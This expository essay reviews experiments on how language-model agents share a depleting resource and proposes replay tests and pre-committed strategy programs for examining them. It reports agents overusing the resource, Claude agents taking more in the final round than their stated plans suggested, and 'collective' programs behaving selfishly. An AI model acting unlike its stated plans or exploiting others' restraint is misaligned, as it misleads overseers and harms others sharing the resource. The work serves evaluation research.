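The main hypothesis was that agents with a reserve would request roughly their operating cost when others took little. Llama and Nova agents did so, but Claude agents did not. Llama agents would request 30 units or more without a reserve and about 18 with one. Among Nova agents with a reserve, 27% would take more as others took more, and 22% showed no pattern that the researchers could classify.

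Downes and colleagues also expected the reserve to make the agents' mix of strategies more like people's. It did so only slightly for Nova and not at all for the other two. No agent that answered the questions chose to take the maximum whatever the others did. In a similar exercise based on a different game, about 30% of people made the equivalent choice.

The experiment had a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. Agents received everything they requested even when the store was empty, and the store could never collapse because it regained 30 units whenever it was emptied. One agent's requests therefore had no effect on any other agent. The 47 agents whose reserves ran out had requested too little and could have requested more without affecting the others.

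Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were following the cooperative story in their instructions instead of the payoffs. That fits the results, but agents that believed the description of a shared, limited store also had a reason to request less. The reserve version also changed several things at once, including the arithmetic, the information displayed and the threat of removal. Agents may have requested less because they inferred a target from the new numbers, whether or not running out had any consequences.

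The ten answers also did not reflect part of what the agents did in play. Claude agents requested more in the last round than their average in the middle of the game, by 17.7 units without a reserve and 6.0 units with one. Their stated plans hardly differed between the two versions, so an observer who had only those plans would not have expected the gap.

The larger problem for studying resource shifts is that the questions varied what others took but never the stock or its regrowth, so they can't show whether an agent would cut its requests because the stock was running low.

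### A replay test for a changing lake

A suitable test would vary the state of the resource and the other agents' restraint separately. Suppose five agents share GovSim's lake, and researchers replay one agent's choice. In the starting case, the lake holds 60 tons of fish, the fish left after the harvest double, and the agent learns in advance that the other four will take six tons each.

The researchers change only the stock, then only the growth factor, then only what the other four take. The table shows how many tons the agent would take under five simple rules.

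| Rule | Stock of 100, 80 or 60 tons | Growth factor of 3, 2 or 1.5 | Others take 4, 6 or 8 tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an equal share of the safe catch | 10, 8, 6 | 8, 6, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Take all of the safe catch that others leave | 26, 16, 6 | 16, 6, 0 | 14, 6, 0 |
| Take a fifth of the whole stock | 20, 16, 12 | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12 |
| Copy the others | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 8 |
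| Always take ten tons | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |

An agent that takes less when the stock is lower isn't just repeating a habit or copying the others, but it may still be overusing the lake. An agent that takes a fifth of the whole stock also cuts its catch after a loss, and five such agents would empty the lake in a month. The observer has to check whether the catch is within the safe amount, as well as whether it falls when the stock does.

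Taking less when growth is slower is better evidence of prudence. The number of fish in the lake is the same in each case, so a smaller catch would show that the agent uses information about growth. But a patient agent that cared only about its own future catches might do the same, so the smaller catch would not show concern for the group.

If the agent takes more when the others hold back, the total catch determines whether it is overusing the lake. When the others take four tons each, an agent that takes 14 brings the total to 30, which is unfair to the others but keeps the stock at 60. If it takes 20, the total is 36 and the stock falls to 48. Repeated results like the second would show that the agent's overuse depends on the others' restraint. They would not show whether it meant to exploit the others or misjudged how much could be caught without shrinking the stock.

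An agent that copies the others might be trying to be fair, to punish heavy fishing or to get its share before the fish run out. If its catch doesn't change with the others' catches, it could be sticking to a fair share or ignoring them. The replays with different stocks and growth factors would help distinguish these last two explanations.

A harder version would leave out the growth factor and test whether the agent can work it out from last month's record. The earlier stock, the catch and the growth factor together determine the current stock, so researchers couldn't change the growth factor alone and would need at least three versions of the record.

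| Last month's stock | Group's catch | Fish left | Stock now | Growth factor | Equal share of the safe catch now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 2 | 6 |

The second version has the same catch as the first and the same earlier stock as the third. If the agent takes less only in the second version, it has probably noticed that growth slowed. The instructions would also have to mention that growth can change. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiments, agents hardly ever tried the recovered server on their own unless they had read that it could recover.

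Replays show how an agent tends to choose, but they may not explain a particular choice. If an agent takes ten tons in 70% of replays with fast growth and in 40% with slow growth, growth clearly affects how much it takes. But it often takes ten tons even when growth is slow, so an observer can't be sure that fast growth was the reason it took ten tons on a particular day.

### Reading a strategy before play

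Having the agent commit to a strategy in advance removes some of this guesswork. In their study of hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a Python program. Developers can read the program, test it and reject it before it plays. They can also compare it with the description, which is a much more direct check than comparing an agent's stated reasons with its catches.

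The researchers collected 9,216 programs for three games. They ran each program through every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds, which gave 5,461 situations. Some programs made random choices, so the researchers repeated each sequence 30 times. Replaying every sequence was possible only because the players had just two options in each round.

In the shared-resource game, those options were restrained and intensive extraction. Willis and colleagues read some of the programs and concluded that these responded mainly to the remaining stock and less to what opponents did. In later rounds, Claude's selfish programs were more restrained than its collective ones, probably because they had extracted so much early on that little was left. Agents that cut back in response to scarcity can therefore be the same ones that caused it.

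The wording of an agent's instructions can also mislead an observer. The researchers used four words to ask for group-minded strategies: altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial. In the shared-resource game, the programs that all three models wrote for "collective" behaved more like the selfish programs than like those written for the other three words. An observer who read only the instructions would have expected more restraint than the programs showed.

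The game kept the same growth rule throughout, and its two options would be too few for a test with slower growth. When every player chooses restraint, the group takes half the stock S. At the usual growth rate, a full stock then recovers completely. If the growth rate were half as large, the next round's stock would be

S − S²/(4K),

where K is the carrying capacity. This is always less than S, so a full stock would fall to 75% of capacity, then to 61%, and keep shrinking. Even the most cautious program would be overusing the resource, and a fair test would need to let players take less.

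With such an option, an observer could check whether each program estimates growth from earlier rounds. A program that looks only at the current stock would keep harvesting at the old rate until slower growth had already reduced the stock.
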